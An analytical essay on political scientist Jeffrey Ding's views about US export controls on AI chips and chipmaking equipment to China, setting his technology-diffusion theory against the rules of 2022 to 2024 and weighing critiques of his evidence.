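# Jeffrey Ding's views on US export controls and technology restrictions on China

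## Ding's theory of how technology makes countries powerful

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to a foreign country or firm, or require a license for it. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep China from buying advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, and equipment for making such chips. The policy raises a question that predates AI, which is whether a country should stay ahead by denying its rival key technology or by making better use of technology itself. A country can try both, though the two sometimes conflict.

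Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the second matters much more. He finished a doctorate at Oxford in 2021 and did research at Stanford and at CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University. Since 2018 he has written the roughly weekly *ChinAI Newsletter*, which translates Chinese writing on AI. The opinions in the translations belong to their Chinese authors and are a poor guide to his own. He bases his view on a theory of how technology makes countries powerful, which he first set out in his Oxford thesis, *The rise and fall of great technologies and powers*, and then in a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

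### The theory, step by step

Scholars of international relations have mostly used the idea of "leading sectors" to explain how technology makes countries powerful. In this account, a country gets ahead by dominating invention in a few new, fast-growing industries and collecting the monopoly profits. In its review of Ding's book, the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, who described great powers reaching the top "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". If this account is right, inventions are a country's most valuable assets and leaks are the main danger.

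Ding thinks comparisons of countries' technological strength focus too much on invention and too little on adoption. He separates innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce inventions that are new to the world, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread and adopt inventions across its economy, wherever they came from. People tend to compare countries by research budgets, star scientists and highly cited patents, partly because these are easy to count, but they mostly track innovation capacity.

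Ding's theory is about economic power. He told Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, that economic strength is the most fungible kind because a country can convert it into military strength and prestige. In his theory, a great power has an economy that is both large and advanced, and productivity growth sustains that position over decades.

Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, can raise productivity across a whole economy. These technologies keep improving, have uses in most industries, and reach their full effect only when those industries develop complementary inventions. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an interview with the economics podcast The New Bazaar, Ding offered a test for identifying them. He said that advances in AI will transform electric vehicles, but advances in electric vehicles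 do little for AI. An electric car is an important product with one use, transportation, so a country could lead the world in making them without becoming much more productive overall.

Ding also argues that no country can monopolize innovation in a technology as broad as electricity or AI. No one country will have the only frontier firms, he says, and even the most advanced economies get most of their productivity advances from abroad. When Schneider asked whether a country could keep the brains or the intellectual property inside its borders, Ding said no, and contrasted general-purpose technologies with pharmaceutical secrets. Much of his later policy argument depends on this claim, but it applies only to inventions, which spread through papers, patents and people's knowledge. A machine that only one firm in the world knows how to build is no easier to copy because AI is a broad field.

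Adoption is slow, too. When factory owners first bought electric motors, they put one where the central steam engine had stood and left the old system of shafts and belts in place. Productivity barely rose until they rearranged the whole factory so that each machine ran on its own motor, which depended on power stations and steam turbines. One way to measure diffusion is to count the years from when 1% of firms in an early-adopting sector use the technology to when the median sector reaches 50%. Ding told Schneider that, by measures like this, diffusion has sped up slightly but still takes several decades. He also cited a 2018 Census Bureau survey in which fewer than 3% of US firms used machine learning, though that figure predates ChatGPT by four years and is weak evidence of adoption now.

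The obvious objection is that AI might improve itself, with AI systems helping to build better ones, and spread far faster than electric motors did. Ding told The New Bazaar in December 2024 that this is the main counterargument he hears from people in national security. He answered that commercial use would still be messy, because people would need to monitor the systems and organizations would need time to adapt. He acknowledged his uncertainty ("we're all just kind of monkeys throwing darts") and asked only that people consider historical comparisons alongside forecasts from inside the labs. AI systems now do a growing share of the leading labs' own research, which makes the claim about self-improvement a good deal stronger. Ding's reply about the rest of the economy doesn't depend on that claim being wrong, but it now has to apply to much more capable systems than he was discussing then.

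Ding writes in his book that if adoption decides the outcome, "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most". An engineering discipline turns scattered know-how into standard practice, he argues, which makes the technology easier for everyone else to adopt. A firm with no AI researchers can still follow a protocol for adapting an existing model to its own business. Markets tend to supply too little engineering training, because a firm that pays for it may lose the worker to a competitor. Cardiff Garcia, the podcast's host, wondered whether AI might require skills other than engineering, and Ding granted that creativity or good communication could matter as well. This is a sizable concession, because he compares countries by their supply of engineers.

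### Britain, Germany and Japan

Ding's evidence is historical, and he limits the claims he bases on it. He told the think tank ECIPE (2025) that the book addresses how technology drove Britain's rise, assuming it did, but does not claim to explain why Britain became a great power.

Ding explains Britain's lead in the first industrial revolution by pointing to iron, metalworking and machinery, which spread gradually through the whole economy, rather than to the usual examples of cotton textiles and inventors such as James Watt. Inventive genius can't explain Britain's lead, because France was producing many of the major breakthroughs at the time. Britain's advantage was a higher average level of technical literacy among its machinists and early mechanical engineers, some of whom learned applied mechanics at night lectures in mechanics' institutes. Ding uses the case to distinguish inventing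 a machine from having enough people who can install one and keep it running, which the usual account of Watt conflates.

In the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, Germany led in science. It had the world's leading chemical industry, and the United States sent its best chemistry students there for their doctorates. But the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to interchangeable manufacturing, which means making parts so uniform that any one of them fits any unit. American firms spread the practice from sewing machines to bicycles and then to other industries. Universities founded on federal land grants trained mechanical engineers across the country, well beyond the elite schools. The leading-sector view has trouble explaining how a country could pull ahead without being at the scientific frontier.

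Japan was expected to overtake the United States but did not. By the 1980s Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and key semiconductor components, and a late-1980s poll found more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet military threat. Japan closed most of its productivity gap with the United States (Ding told Schneider it reached about 90% of the US level) but stalled in the 1990s. Ding stresses that Japan adopted computers more slowly than the United States did, especially in services, and trained too few software engineers. Japan's education ministry controlled the curriculum centrally and built up a few centers of excellence, while American universities set up computer science departments as they saw fit and attracted students from abroad.

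He uses the Soviet Union in much the same way. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country, and it had launched the first satellite. But its planned economy gave ordinary firms little reason to adopt new technology, and the country never computerized at scale.

The book won the 2025 Lepgold Prize for the best book in international relations, and it has drawn some serious criticism. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*, includes reviews by five scholars and a response from Ding. Drezner, whose claim about leading sectors Ding had disputed, is now persuaded by Ding's argument that the field paid those sectors too much attention.

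David Kang of the University of Southern California challenged the Japanese case. He argued that Japan had so many fewer people than the United States that it would have needed a far higher income per head to match the US economy in size, which nobody expected. On this view, Japan's failure to catch up can be explained without computers. Ding replied that Japan's challenge was real, since at its peak in the early 1990s its income per head was around 85% of the US figure and its total output was 71%, compared with about 65% for China's output today.

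The two Japanese figures can't have been measured the same way. Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, and half the people at 85% of the income makes an economy a little over 40% as large. The 71% presumably reflects market exchange rates at a time when the yen was very strong. So Kang's point partly holds, because Japan was never as close to overtaking the United States in total size as the 71% suggests. But population doesn't explain why Japan stopped catching up in output per head, which is what Ding's theory is about. Kang blames decades of avoided economic reform, and Ding has said that fiscal and monetary policy played a part. It seems fair to treat slow computerization as one of several causes, though the case doesn't show how much it mattered.

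Drezner objected that the theory works only in hindsight, and that it gives policymakers little guidance unless someone can tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. The objection has some merit. Ding himself often cites, as a warning, a senior US official who around 2003 described the potential of nanotechnology as nearly biblical. He replied to Drezner and colleagues that patent data offer early signs, because a general-purpose technology shows up in patents from many unrelated fields. By that measure, AI looks more general than biotechnology. Drezner also objected that the book leaves out politics, and Ding largely agreed that this work remains to be done.

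Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, raised the question that matters most for export controls. The book explains diffusion mainly by a country's own institutions, and they asked whether dependence on foreign platforms or supply chains could create a bottleneck that good schools and plentiful engineers can't overcome. Ding didn't address this in his roundtable reply, though he had already worked on the problem elsewhere.

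### What makes a chip strategic

Which goods deserve a government's attention in the first place? Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, an article for the journal *Security Studies*, complained that officials use the word "strategic" for almost anything high-tech, and proposed a rough formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is how useful the asset is to the economy or the military. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the firm or military service making the decision. Without intervention, that firm or service does too little or takes too much risk. Nationalization is the degree to which the effect favors one country over its rivals, not state ownership. Because the three terms are multiplied together, an asset that scores near zero on any of them isn't strategic. Infantry machine guns are very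 important, but almost any country can make or buy them. Published basic science is important and its benefits spread widely, but rivals can read it too.

Ding and Dafoe then distinguish three kinds of externality:

- **Cumulative:** early leaders build up experience and scale that newcomers can't easily match. China's makers of aircraft engines still trail the top producers despite government support.
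- **Infrastructure:** the asset raises productivity far beyond the firm that pays for it, as American railroads did in the nineteenth century.
- **Dependency:** the asset has few suppliers and few substitutes, so someone can cut it off. Before the First World War Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives, and a British blockade stopped the shipments.

Chips meet all three, as Ding explained in an interview with Behuniak, *Jeffrey Ding on Assessing the Implications of Huawei's 7-nm Chip* (2023). Barriers to entry are very high. Even the United States has no firm that can build the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML makes to print the finest circuits. Better chips also raise productivity in cars, computing and the many internet businesses that run on them. And a few firms and countries dominate certain stages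 of design and production, which lets a government cut off a rival. Ding's example was the American rule of October 2022.

Ding does not deny that chips are strategic or that a chokepoint can work. He told Behuniak that in an ideal world of free trade, every country would specialize and everyone would gain, but that states have rivals and so "need to protect certain assets as strategic."

Ding's reservations are about what the US could lose by restricting sales. He and Dafoe used semiconductor manufacturing equipment as an example of conflicting reasons. American firms held about half the world market, so Washington could exploit China's dependence on them. But this is also a cumulative industry, where the best policy is to sell as much as possible worldwide. Every sale to China that an American firm gives up may go to a European or Japanese competitor and help it catch up. The loss would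 be smaller if the European and Japanese governments agreed to impose the same rules.

Ding and Dafoe found a cautionary case in the 1980s, when the United States declared its whole machine tool industry strategic and got Japan and others to limit their exports for five years. For many standard tools, the United States did not depend dangerously on any supplier. The limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, which left the United States with fewer alternatives to Japan. Ding and Dafoe would have targeted a few narrow categories that Japan dominated, such as grinders for ceramics.

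Ding and Dafoe placed AI mainly under infrastructure. They thought dependency had drawn "a disproportionate share of the attention", with analysts focused on whether the United States could deny China computing power. One can accept their classification and still favor controls. Spreading AI through an economy takes chips, and a country that can't get enough of them may adopt AI more slowly, however many engineers it trains. The formula doesn't provide a way to weigh that slowdown against the lost sales. Ding and Dafoe call the framework diagnostic and warn against going straight from the label "strategic" to a policy.

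### Romantic realism

Ding was also wary of thinking in national blocs in a talk at EA Global, a conference series of the effective altruism movement. The organizers posted the recording on November 21, 2020, under the title *Bringing techno-globalism back* (EA Global, 2020). He criticized techno-nationalism, which treats the nation-state as the basic unit for understanding technology. He argued that talk of decoupling, an AI arms race and a tech Cold War all starts from that assumption, while technology advances in a globalizing world.

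Techno-globalism is the opposing view, that technology advances through networks that cross borders, so national control is limited and costly. Ding set aside the "end of geography" version, in which location stops mattering, as too easy to refute. He called his own version "romantically realist". "Realist" presumably means accepting that states are rivals and will act as rivals, as he and Behuniak did three years later.

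China's chip industry shows why treating countries as the unit of analysis can mislead. Ding told Behuniak that some of its strongest companies are what the scholar Doug Fuller calls hybrids. They have their headquarters and most of their staff in China, but foreign investors largely control them and their directors are often foreign. Ding's point was that China has trouble even defining the self-sufficiency it wants, since it is unclear whether such a firm's success counts as Chinese. He still held to the broader view in July 2025, when he presented slides titled *U.S.-China economic interdependence has not declined — it has standardized!* (Ding, 2025) to dispute what he described as a growing consensus that decoupling was well underway.

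He also told Behuniak that the more China tries to be self-sufficient, the worse it will do, because growth and access to key technologies both depend on being part of global networks. He meant this as a reason for Americans to worry less about that effort. But it also implies that China should suffer if other countries cut it off from those networks, which is awkward for a critic of export controls.

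## The first chip controls and China's position in AI, 2022 to 2023

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the means of making them. Its rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a license to send China such chips, computers containing them, or equipment for making advanced chips. Americans and American companies also needed a license to help develop or produce advanced chips in China, even if they couldn't tell what the chips were for. The department said it would presume against granting most of these licenses. According to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the rule covered chips that were both very powerful processors and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. These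 included the chips that companies link together to train large AI models, but not those in game consoles. The same analysis describes the equipment limits as covering machinery for making processors at roughly 16 nanometers or below (a loose label for a manufacturing generation, where smaller is newer). The department gave mainly military reasons, saying that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to speed up military decisions. It also objected to China's use of AI to surveil its citizens.

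Ding and Dafoe had warned that when American firms give up sales to China, competitors may take those sales. CSIS discussed a similar worry, that Nvidia's lost revenue would go to Chinese chip designers, who would use it to catch up. CSIS said the rule guarded against this by also cutting China off from American design software, factory equipment and equipment parts. The rule also barred factories elsewhere that relied on American tools from making high-end AI chips for Chinese designers. The ban on chip sales would therefore help Chinese designers mainly if Chinese factories could make competitive chips with the machines they already had or could still get.

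### Measuring the diffusion deficit

In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, his February 24 testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Ding (2023) argued that the country was "far from being a science and technology superpower." He pointed out that the commission's own 2022 report to Congress mentioned "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice. He said China had a diffusion deficit, meaning strong innovation capacity but weak diffusion capacity. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) makes the same case for an academic audience.

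He measured the deficit using the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which a United Nations agency ranks countries on many indicators. He sorted indicators into two groups. The innovation group included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. The diffusion group included the strength of links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's ranks within each group, so a lower average is better.

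| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

The United States also ranked lower on diffusion than on innovation, so only part of China's 33.4-place gap should be read as a Chinese weakness. The difference between the two countries is a better measure of that weakness. They were 1.9 places apart on innovation and 20.3 apart on diffusion.

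These numbers depend partly on how Ding sorted the indicators, and some could go in either group. Links between businesses and universities, for example, help firms both adopt and invent technology, and Ding calls the two processes "entangled, overlapping." Averaging ranks also adds some noise, because a rank doesn't show how far apart two countries are. Where many countries have similar scores, a small difference can lower a country's rank by twenty places.

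A bigger problem is that the two groups of indicators seem to measure different parts of a country. A country of 1.4 billion people will probably score well when judged by its three best universities and three biggest research spenders, even if its average university and firm are mediocre. Diffusion indicators tend to cover the whole population. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine Asterisk, Ding mentioned that he had looked at one such indicator, household access to computers. By this method, most very large middle-income countries would probably show a diffusion deficit.

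Ding could reply that this is his point, since growth depends on the average firm. But then part of the deficit just reflects that China is poorer than the United States, and poorer countries sometimes grow quickly because they have more left to adopt. Ding's testimony acknowledges these "advantages of backwardness." The index is decent evidence that China was far behind in 2020, but weaker evidence that it would fail to catch up.

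He backed up the index with direct measures of technology adoption. China ranked 83rd, 67 places behind the United States, on a 2017 index of access to and use of information technology. In 2018, American firms averaged a cloud adoption rate above 85%, more than double the Chinese rate. Firms generally need cloud computing to use AI. But both figures were about five years old when he testified, so Chinese adoption could have changed, and neither measures the adoption of AI itself. In a later podcast, Sinica's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, the host asked him whether China was closing the deficit.

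China had also spread some technologies very fast, such as mobile payments and high-speed rail. Ding told Asterisk that mobile payments were a special case. Few people in China had credit cards, so mobile payments had no established system to displace, and they took little skill to use. He said industrial robots, industrial software and cloud computing are different because firms need trained people and experience with earlier generations to adopt them. He expected AI to follow the slower pattern. This prediction supports his argument better than the index does, because it gives a reason why AI adoption in particular would lag.

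China's position in AI depended on how many people it could train. Ding complained that other analysts counted China's computer science graduates without considering the quality of their education. As a minimum standard, he proposed counting only universities that employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021, 29 Chinese universities met this standard, compared with 159 American ones.

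The American number is five and a half times the Chinese one, but the test has weaknesses. It ignores the size of universities, so a department that trains thousands of engineers counts the same as one that trains fifty. Publishing research at a top conference is also an odd measure of how well a university teaches ordinary engineers to adapt an existing model. In the Asterisk interview, Ding remembered the figures as about 400 for the United States and 100 for China, which is still a large American lead.

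Ding blamed the shortage partly on how Beijing spends its money. In 2018 China's public spending on education was a smaller share of its economy than in Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, but its research spending was a far larger share. He said in the interview that this was because a government can order research spending and hit the target, whereas raising the average level of technical education is much harder. China approved an undergraduate major in AI in 2018, and universities adopted it quickly, but Ding said in his testimony that it was too early to judge the results.

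### What Ding told Congress

Ding (2023) made the same argument to the Senate intelligence committee on September 19, using most of the same figures, in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. Both of his 2023 statements end with three recommendations.

Ding's first recommendation was to "keep calm" and stop overhyping China's capabilities. In February he added that the status quo is sometimes a defensible choice, because even popular interventions in technology can backfire. In September he applied this to AI regulation, saying that claims that American rules would let China race ahead "do not hold water." His second recommendation was to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which operated from 1972 to 1995, so that Congress would get more balanced comparisons of the United States and China. His third was to invest in diffusion by supporting community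 colleges that train AI workers and setting up technology centers and field services to help small businesses adopt AI. He thought Washington usually responded to any strategic technology by spending more on research.

Ding does not ask Congress to lift or tighten the chip controls in either statement. He never applies his defense of the status quo to chips, so it would be a stretch to read it as advice to leave the October rule alone, even though the rule was part of the status quo by February 2023.

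Ding told both the commission and the committee that his diffusion argument was about economic growth and had less bearing on military power or control over supply chains, where it may be right to focus on innovation. The October rule has a military purpose and works through supply chains, so the diffusion deficit, even if the measurement is sound, can't show that the rule was a mistake. At most it weakens one motive for stricter controls, the fear that China is about to become the leading economic power through technology. Ding added that militaries have diffusion problems too, because the first military to field a new weapon still has to get it into every unit.

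### Chip shortages as a reason for confidence

Ding made his most direct claims about Chinese AI in 2023 in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay he wrote with the researchers Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao. They argued that fear of China was a bad reason to leave American AI companies unregulated, because Chinese developers were behind, depended heavily on American research and technology, and already faced stricter rules than American developers. The essay discussed export controls only as background.

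The three wrote that China trailed by "years, not months" in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ding explained the basis for this kind of estimate to Asterisk. He and Xiao had found that Chinese labs took one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. That finding covers only one model, so it is weak evidence of how quickly China would match the next one.

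He offered several explanations unrelated to chips. OpenAI and DeepMind were free to experiment, while the best Chinese labs had to meet commercial targets, so it made sense for them to wait until someone else had shown that an approach worked. Censorship made public chatbots risky for the companies that ran them. In his Senate testimony, he also cited a shortage of good training data in Chinese. He warned against judging China's strength in AI by announcements. Observers had treated Wu Dao 2.0, a Chinese model, as a sign of China's growing strength, but its makers never released a paper or gave the public access, and by 2023 nobody talked about it.

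Chips were also on the list. In a passage that Ding reprinted in his Senate testimony, the essay said Chinese factories could only make chips several generations behind the best, which forced many Chinese labs to rely on American chips. The researchers had found 17 Chinese models that used Nvidia chips and only three that used Chinese-made chips. One of the three was Huawei's 2021 model PanGu-α. Its developers appeared to have trained it with much less computing power than is considered good practice.

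This is hard to reconcile with a skeptical view of chip controls. If a chip shortage was helping to keep China behind, a policy that worsened the shortage would help too. Ding and his coauthors came close to saying so when they wrote that Beijing must be worried that the restrictions would "hobble its AI companies and researchers."

However, the survey covered models from 2020 to 2022, a period almost entirely before the October rule, so this evidence does not show that the controls had worked. Its count of 17 against three shows how much Chinese labs depended on American chips when they could still buy them freely. That dependence gave Washington leverage, but it also meant that American firms were earning the money and setting the standards.

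Chinese labs could still get very good chips for most of 2023. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how Nvidia made two versions of its top chips for China, the A800 and H800, and slowed their connections to other chips to stay below the 600-gigabyte limit. Chinese labs could also legally rent the best chips through American cloud companies, as Ding and his coauthors noted. The United States tightened the rule on October 17, 2023. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, the government said the original controls had left China with chips that could train AI models almost as well as the best. Because Chinese labs could mostly avoid the controls that year, it is hard to draw conclusions from it about how strict controls would work.

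Ding also treated chips as only one factor because he doubted that progress in AI came mainly from computing power. He told Asterisk he was "not completely bought in" on the idea that scale dominates everything. He thought the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, for example, owed less to size than to training models on human judgments of their answers, and he had seen nothing like this training in the 26 Chinese models he reviewed. So a Chinese lab with plenty of chips might still have been behind. But if computing power mattered more than he thought, the chip shortage did too, and the case for controls was stronger than his 2023 writing suggests.

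In the Senate testimony, he tried to bring the discussion back to adoption. He said almost everyone was asking which country would build the next big model, rather than what happened after that. Citing *The LLM Implementation Gap*, an issue of his newsletter, he said China still seemed to have trouble making these models cheap enough for small and medium-sized businesses. He called this research preliminary.

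### Huawei's 7-nanometer chip

In 2023 the Chinese electronics company Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometer chip made by SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker. A year earlier SMIC's best process had been 14 nanometers, and CSIS had described the October rule as an attempt to shut down even that production line. The phone looked like proof that the controls had failed.

Ding interpreted it differently when he spoke to Behuniak on October 4. He called the chip an "impressive breakthrough" but stressed that SMIC had made it with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, because China can't buy ASML's EUV machines. DUV machines can't print lines that fine in one pass. Ding compared the process to drawing a grid with a tool that is too coarse, then drawing more grids on top, each shifted slightly, until the spaces between the lines are small enough.

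Each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of error. If each exposure succeeded 95% of the time, four in a row would all succeed only about 81% of the time, and a single bad layer can ruin a chip. Extra exposures therefore lower the yield, which is the share of chips that are usable, and raise the cost of each good one. Ding said SMIC's yield was relatively low and its defect rate relatively high, though he gave no figures. He thought this chip might turn out to be an exception.

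Ding concluded that the restriction on EUV machines had been effective, since SMIC had to work around it and China still had no such machine of its own. That judgment applied only to EUV machines, which the Netherlands had kept from China since 2019, well before the October rule. When Behuniak asked about American chip controls in general, Ding said it was "still too early to tell." A more expensive workaround may also be good enough for a government willing to pay for it.

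Eight weeks later, in *Tech War or Phony War?*, Fuller (2023) attributed SMIC's success to American licensing of chipmaking equipment, which he argued had been "surprisingly loose" since October 2022. Fuller, whose work on hybrid companies Ding had used in the same interview, agreed that China had made little progress in replacing the critical foreign machines. The two accounts are fairly compatible, because printing a pattern in several passes requires more of the factory's other equipment, such as etching machines. But they imply different policies. If Fuller is right, Huawei got its chip because Washington wrote strict rules and then approved the equipment sales anyway.

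Ding also questioned how much the most advanced chips matter. He told Behuniak that the Huawei chip and older, simpler ones could still be useful in many parts of the economy. He thought the impact of chips that only EUV machines can make "might not be that broad." That seems right for phones, cars and factory equipment, and it fits his theory, but it is less convincing for large AI models. Four months earlier, he and his coauthors had given those models' enormous demand for computing power as the reason competition over chips affects AI.

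Behuniak then asked how the United States should respond to China's drive for technological self-sufficiency. "It is a perfectly rational option not to respond," Ding said. He said that France also has ambitious self-sufficiency goals and that nobody in Washington is working on a response. He conceded that China is a fiercer rival and so a different kind of challenge, but he thought China's drive had achieved little in semiconductors.

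The software that Chinese researchers used suggests they were far from self-sufficient. Ding told Asterisk that in a 2021 survey of people working on computer vision, only about 3% said they would use Chinese frameworks for building AI models instead of American ones such as PyTorch. He also said Chinese developers had recently paid much more attention to building their own software and hardware, and he linked a reorganization of China's science ministry to fears that foreign suppliers would cut the country off. American restrictions gave those fears some basis, so a decision not to respond to China's self-sufficiency efforts is more closely tied to the decision to keep the controls than his comparison with France implies.

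He recommended that the United States accept some dependence on foreign suppliers and spread it across several countries, so that none of them could restrict American access to technology as the United States was restricting China's.

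## The argument for adoption at home over restriction, 2024

In his 2023 testimony, Ding told Congress how to speed up adoption but not what to do about the chip controls. He criticized the controls directly in August 2024, in *The Innovation Fallacy* (Ding, 2024), a *Foreign Affairs* essay adapted from his book. He thought leaders in Washington and Beijing both wrongly assumed that power goes to the country that pioneers the most important inventions. He saw this assumption in Xi Jinping's talk of "disruptive technological innovation" changing history and in Joe Biden's talk of the need to "own the future."

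His argument against the controls has roughly four steps:

1. The controls assume that a country leads by monopolizing innovation in a new, fast-growing industry such as AI.
2. No country can monopolize innovation in a general-purpose technology, so the United States can't cut China off from AI.
3. A general-purpose technology pays off only after many industries use it, so the country that adopts it most widely gains the most.
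4. The United States should therefore concentrate on adoption at home instead of on stopping leaks.

Ding repeated the argument on The New Bazaar in December 2024. He said Washington was building "Fortress America" to keep its "crown jewels" from leaking, when it should "run faster" in a marathon to adopt AI across the economy. He blamed both parties, since the first Trump administration and the Biden administration had followed the same approach.

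### Testing the argument on memory chips

The Biden administration had tightened the controls on December 2, about two weeks before the episode came out. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains why the new rule covered high-bandwidth memory. An AI processor sits idle while it waits for data, so advanced AI chips come with this memory, which supplies data very quickly. One industry analyst estimated that it makes up about half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market. Huawei was buying mostly from Samsung.

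The rule effectively banned sales to China of any version more advanced than one introduced in 2016. It also restricted more chipmaking equipment, partly to make it harder to print fine patterns in several passes, as SMIC had done for Huawei's 7-nanometer chip.

This is a hard case for Ding's second step because three companies in two allied countries can come close to monopolizing a component that AI chips need, even if nobody can monopolize ideas about AI. CSIS thought that successfully cutting China off from this memory would be "a devastating blow to the country's AI ambitions." But success was far from certain. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others had kept buying restricted American equipment through shell companies.

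Ding came close to drawing this distinction himself. He told The New Bazaar that policy should start from what makes AI different from toys, or "even semiconductors." He then recommended running faster because no country could keep AI to itself, which leaves open whether a country could do so with chips. In his essay, Ding moves directly from the claim that no one can monopolize foundational inventions to the claim that cutting China off from AI is unfeasible. Even if both claims are true, the controls might delay China by a few years, which would satisfy some of their supporters.

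The first step in Ding's argument is only partly fair to the government, which gave mainly military reasons for the original rule. An official can want to slow Chinese weapons design without having a theory of economic leadership. But the controls were never only about weapons. CSIS says the memory restrictions were meant to degrade China's AI industry, which is much closer to what Ding was criticizing.

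For the third step, Ding relies mostly on his historical cases. In his Senate testimony, he also cited work by the economist Michelle Alexopoulos. She found that measures of how widely information about new technologies was spreading, such as the number of books published on them, tracked later productivity growth better than research spending and patenting did. This supports his emphasis on know-how, though it doesn't show that know-how could make up for a country's shortage of necessary hardware.

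### Why openness helps adoption

Ding thinks technology restrictions also hurt the country that imposes them. He told The New Bazaar that even the most advanced economies get most of their productivity advances from abroad, so firms and universities need connections to foreign research to quickly adapt what others pioneer. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding wrote that foreign inventions are hard to absorb without the tacit knowledge of the people who developed them, meaning skills that they can't fully write down.

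Economists have found considerable support for this. In his survey *International Technology Diffusion* (Keller, 2004), Wolfgang Keller concluded that people pass on tacit knowledge best face to face. He had also estimated that the spread of technology halves with every additional 1,200 kilometers between countries, though distance mattered less by the 1990s than in the 1970s. But Keller stressed that countries need skilled workers and their own research to use foreign technology. A country therefore can't neglect invention and rely on copying others, and Ding doesn't recommend that.

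To support his case for openness, Ding told the Senate in 2023 that, by one estimate, 93% of total factor productivity gains in rich countries come from knowledge that originated abroad. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital.

The number comes from *Technology spillover through trade and TFP convergence* (Madsen, 2007). Jakob Madsen compiled 135 years of data on productivity and technology imports in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies. He estimated that imported knowledge accounted for 93% of their productivity growth over the past century.

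This is evidence that rich countries have learned a great deal from one another, but it has very little bearing on trade with China. China doesn't belong to the OECD, and Madsen's data end in 2004. Most of the learning he measured happened when a few rich countries did nearly all the world's research. Keller reports that the seven largest industrialized economies still accounted for about 84% of research spending in 1995.

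The 93% figure is also probably least accurate for the United States, the country Ding is advising. *Trade in Ideas* (Eaton and Kortum, 1995) used international patents to estimate where countries' productivity growth came from, and found that OECD countries got almost all of it from abroad, "except for the United States." An earlier version of Madsen's study, *Technology Spillover through Trade and TFP Convergence* (Madsen, 2005), found that the benefits varied greatly from country to country.

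The United States does learn from foreigners. Keller and a coauthor estimated that foreign companies' investments in the country produced about 11% of the growth in American manufacturing productivity during the period they studied. That is a substantial benefit, but the estimate covers only one way the country learns from abroad and isn't directly comparable with the 93%.

Madsen also measured what countries import, whereas chip controls restrict what the United States exports. An American ban on selling processors to China doesn't stop an American engineer from reading a Chinese paper. It could still reduce what Americans learn if it led Beijing to retaliate or researchers to stop working together. China did retaliate in December 2024, but by banning exports of gallium, germanium and other materials to the United States, which restricted supplies rather than the flow of knowledge.

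It isn't clear that knowledge travels mainly through trade. In *Are International R&D Spillovers Trade-Related?*, Keller replaced real trade patterns with random ones and found that countries still seemed to benefit from foreign research, by even more than with the real ones. Critics replied that his random patterns were close to simple averages, and that the benefit disappeared with patterns they considered truly random.

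The argument for openness is therefore stronger for people than for goods. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay, Ding objected both to the chip controls and to denying visas to Chinese graduate students in advanced technical fields. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, he called excluding Chinese students "self-destructive", because they add to America's supply of AI engineers. If tacit knowledge matters as much as he thinks, excluding them would also slow China down, and the United States would have to weigh that against the loss of engineers.

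Ding's own account of China gives a better reason for maintaining ties with it than the 93% figure does. If China is good at inventing technologies but bad at adopting them, the United States could profit from inventions that Chinese firms are slow to use.

### Would a weaker China be more dangerous?

Ding also objects that the controls might work too well. He told The New Bazaar that closing every loophole might hinder China's overall economic growth, and that a weak China might threaten American security more than a strong or stable one. He said American diplomats had held this view for decades, though it now sounded counterintuitive in Washington.

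He based this on the work of Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University who studies "peaking powers," countries whose long rise has slowed but not yet stopped. *The Dangers of Peak China* (Beckley, 2023) describes his study of every case in the past 150 years in which a fast-growing great power had a long slowdown. He found that most of these powers cracked down on dissent at home and expanded abroad, and that none mellowed.

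Beckley argues that rapid growth leaves a country with large ambitions and the military strength to pursue them. When growth slows, its leaders start to think they have limited time. How violently they act depends partly on whether they can still trade. When Japan's postwar boom faded in the 1970s, it could sell its goods abroad and tried to stabilize its position through trade and diplomacy. In the 1930s it faced closed markets and insecure supplies, and it used force. This supports Ding's worry about restrictions that damage China's economy as a whole.

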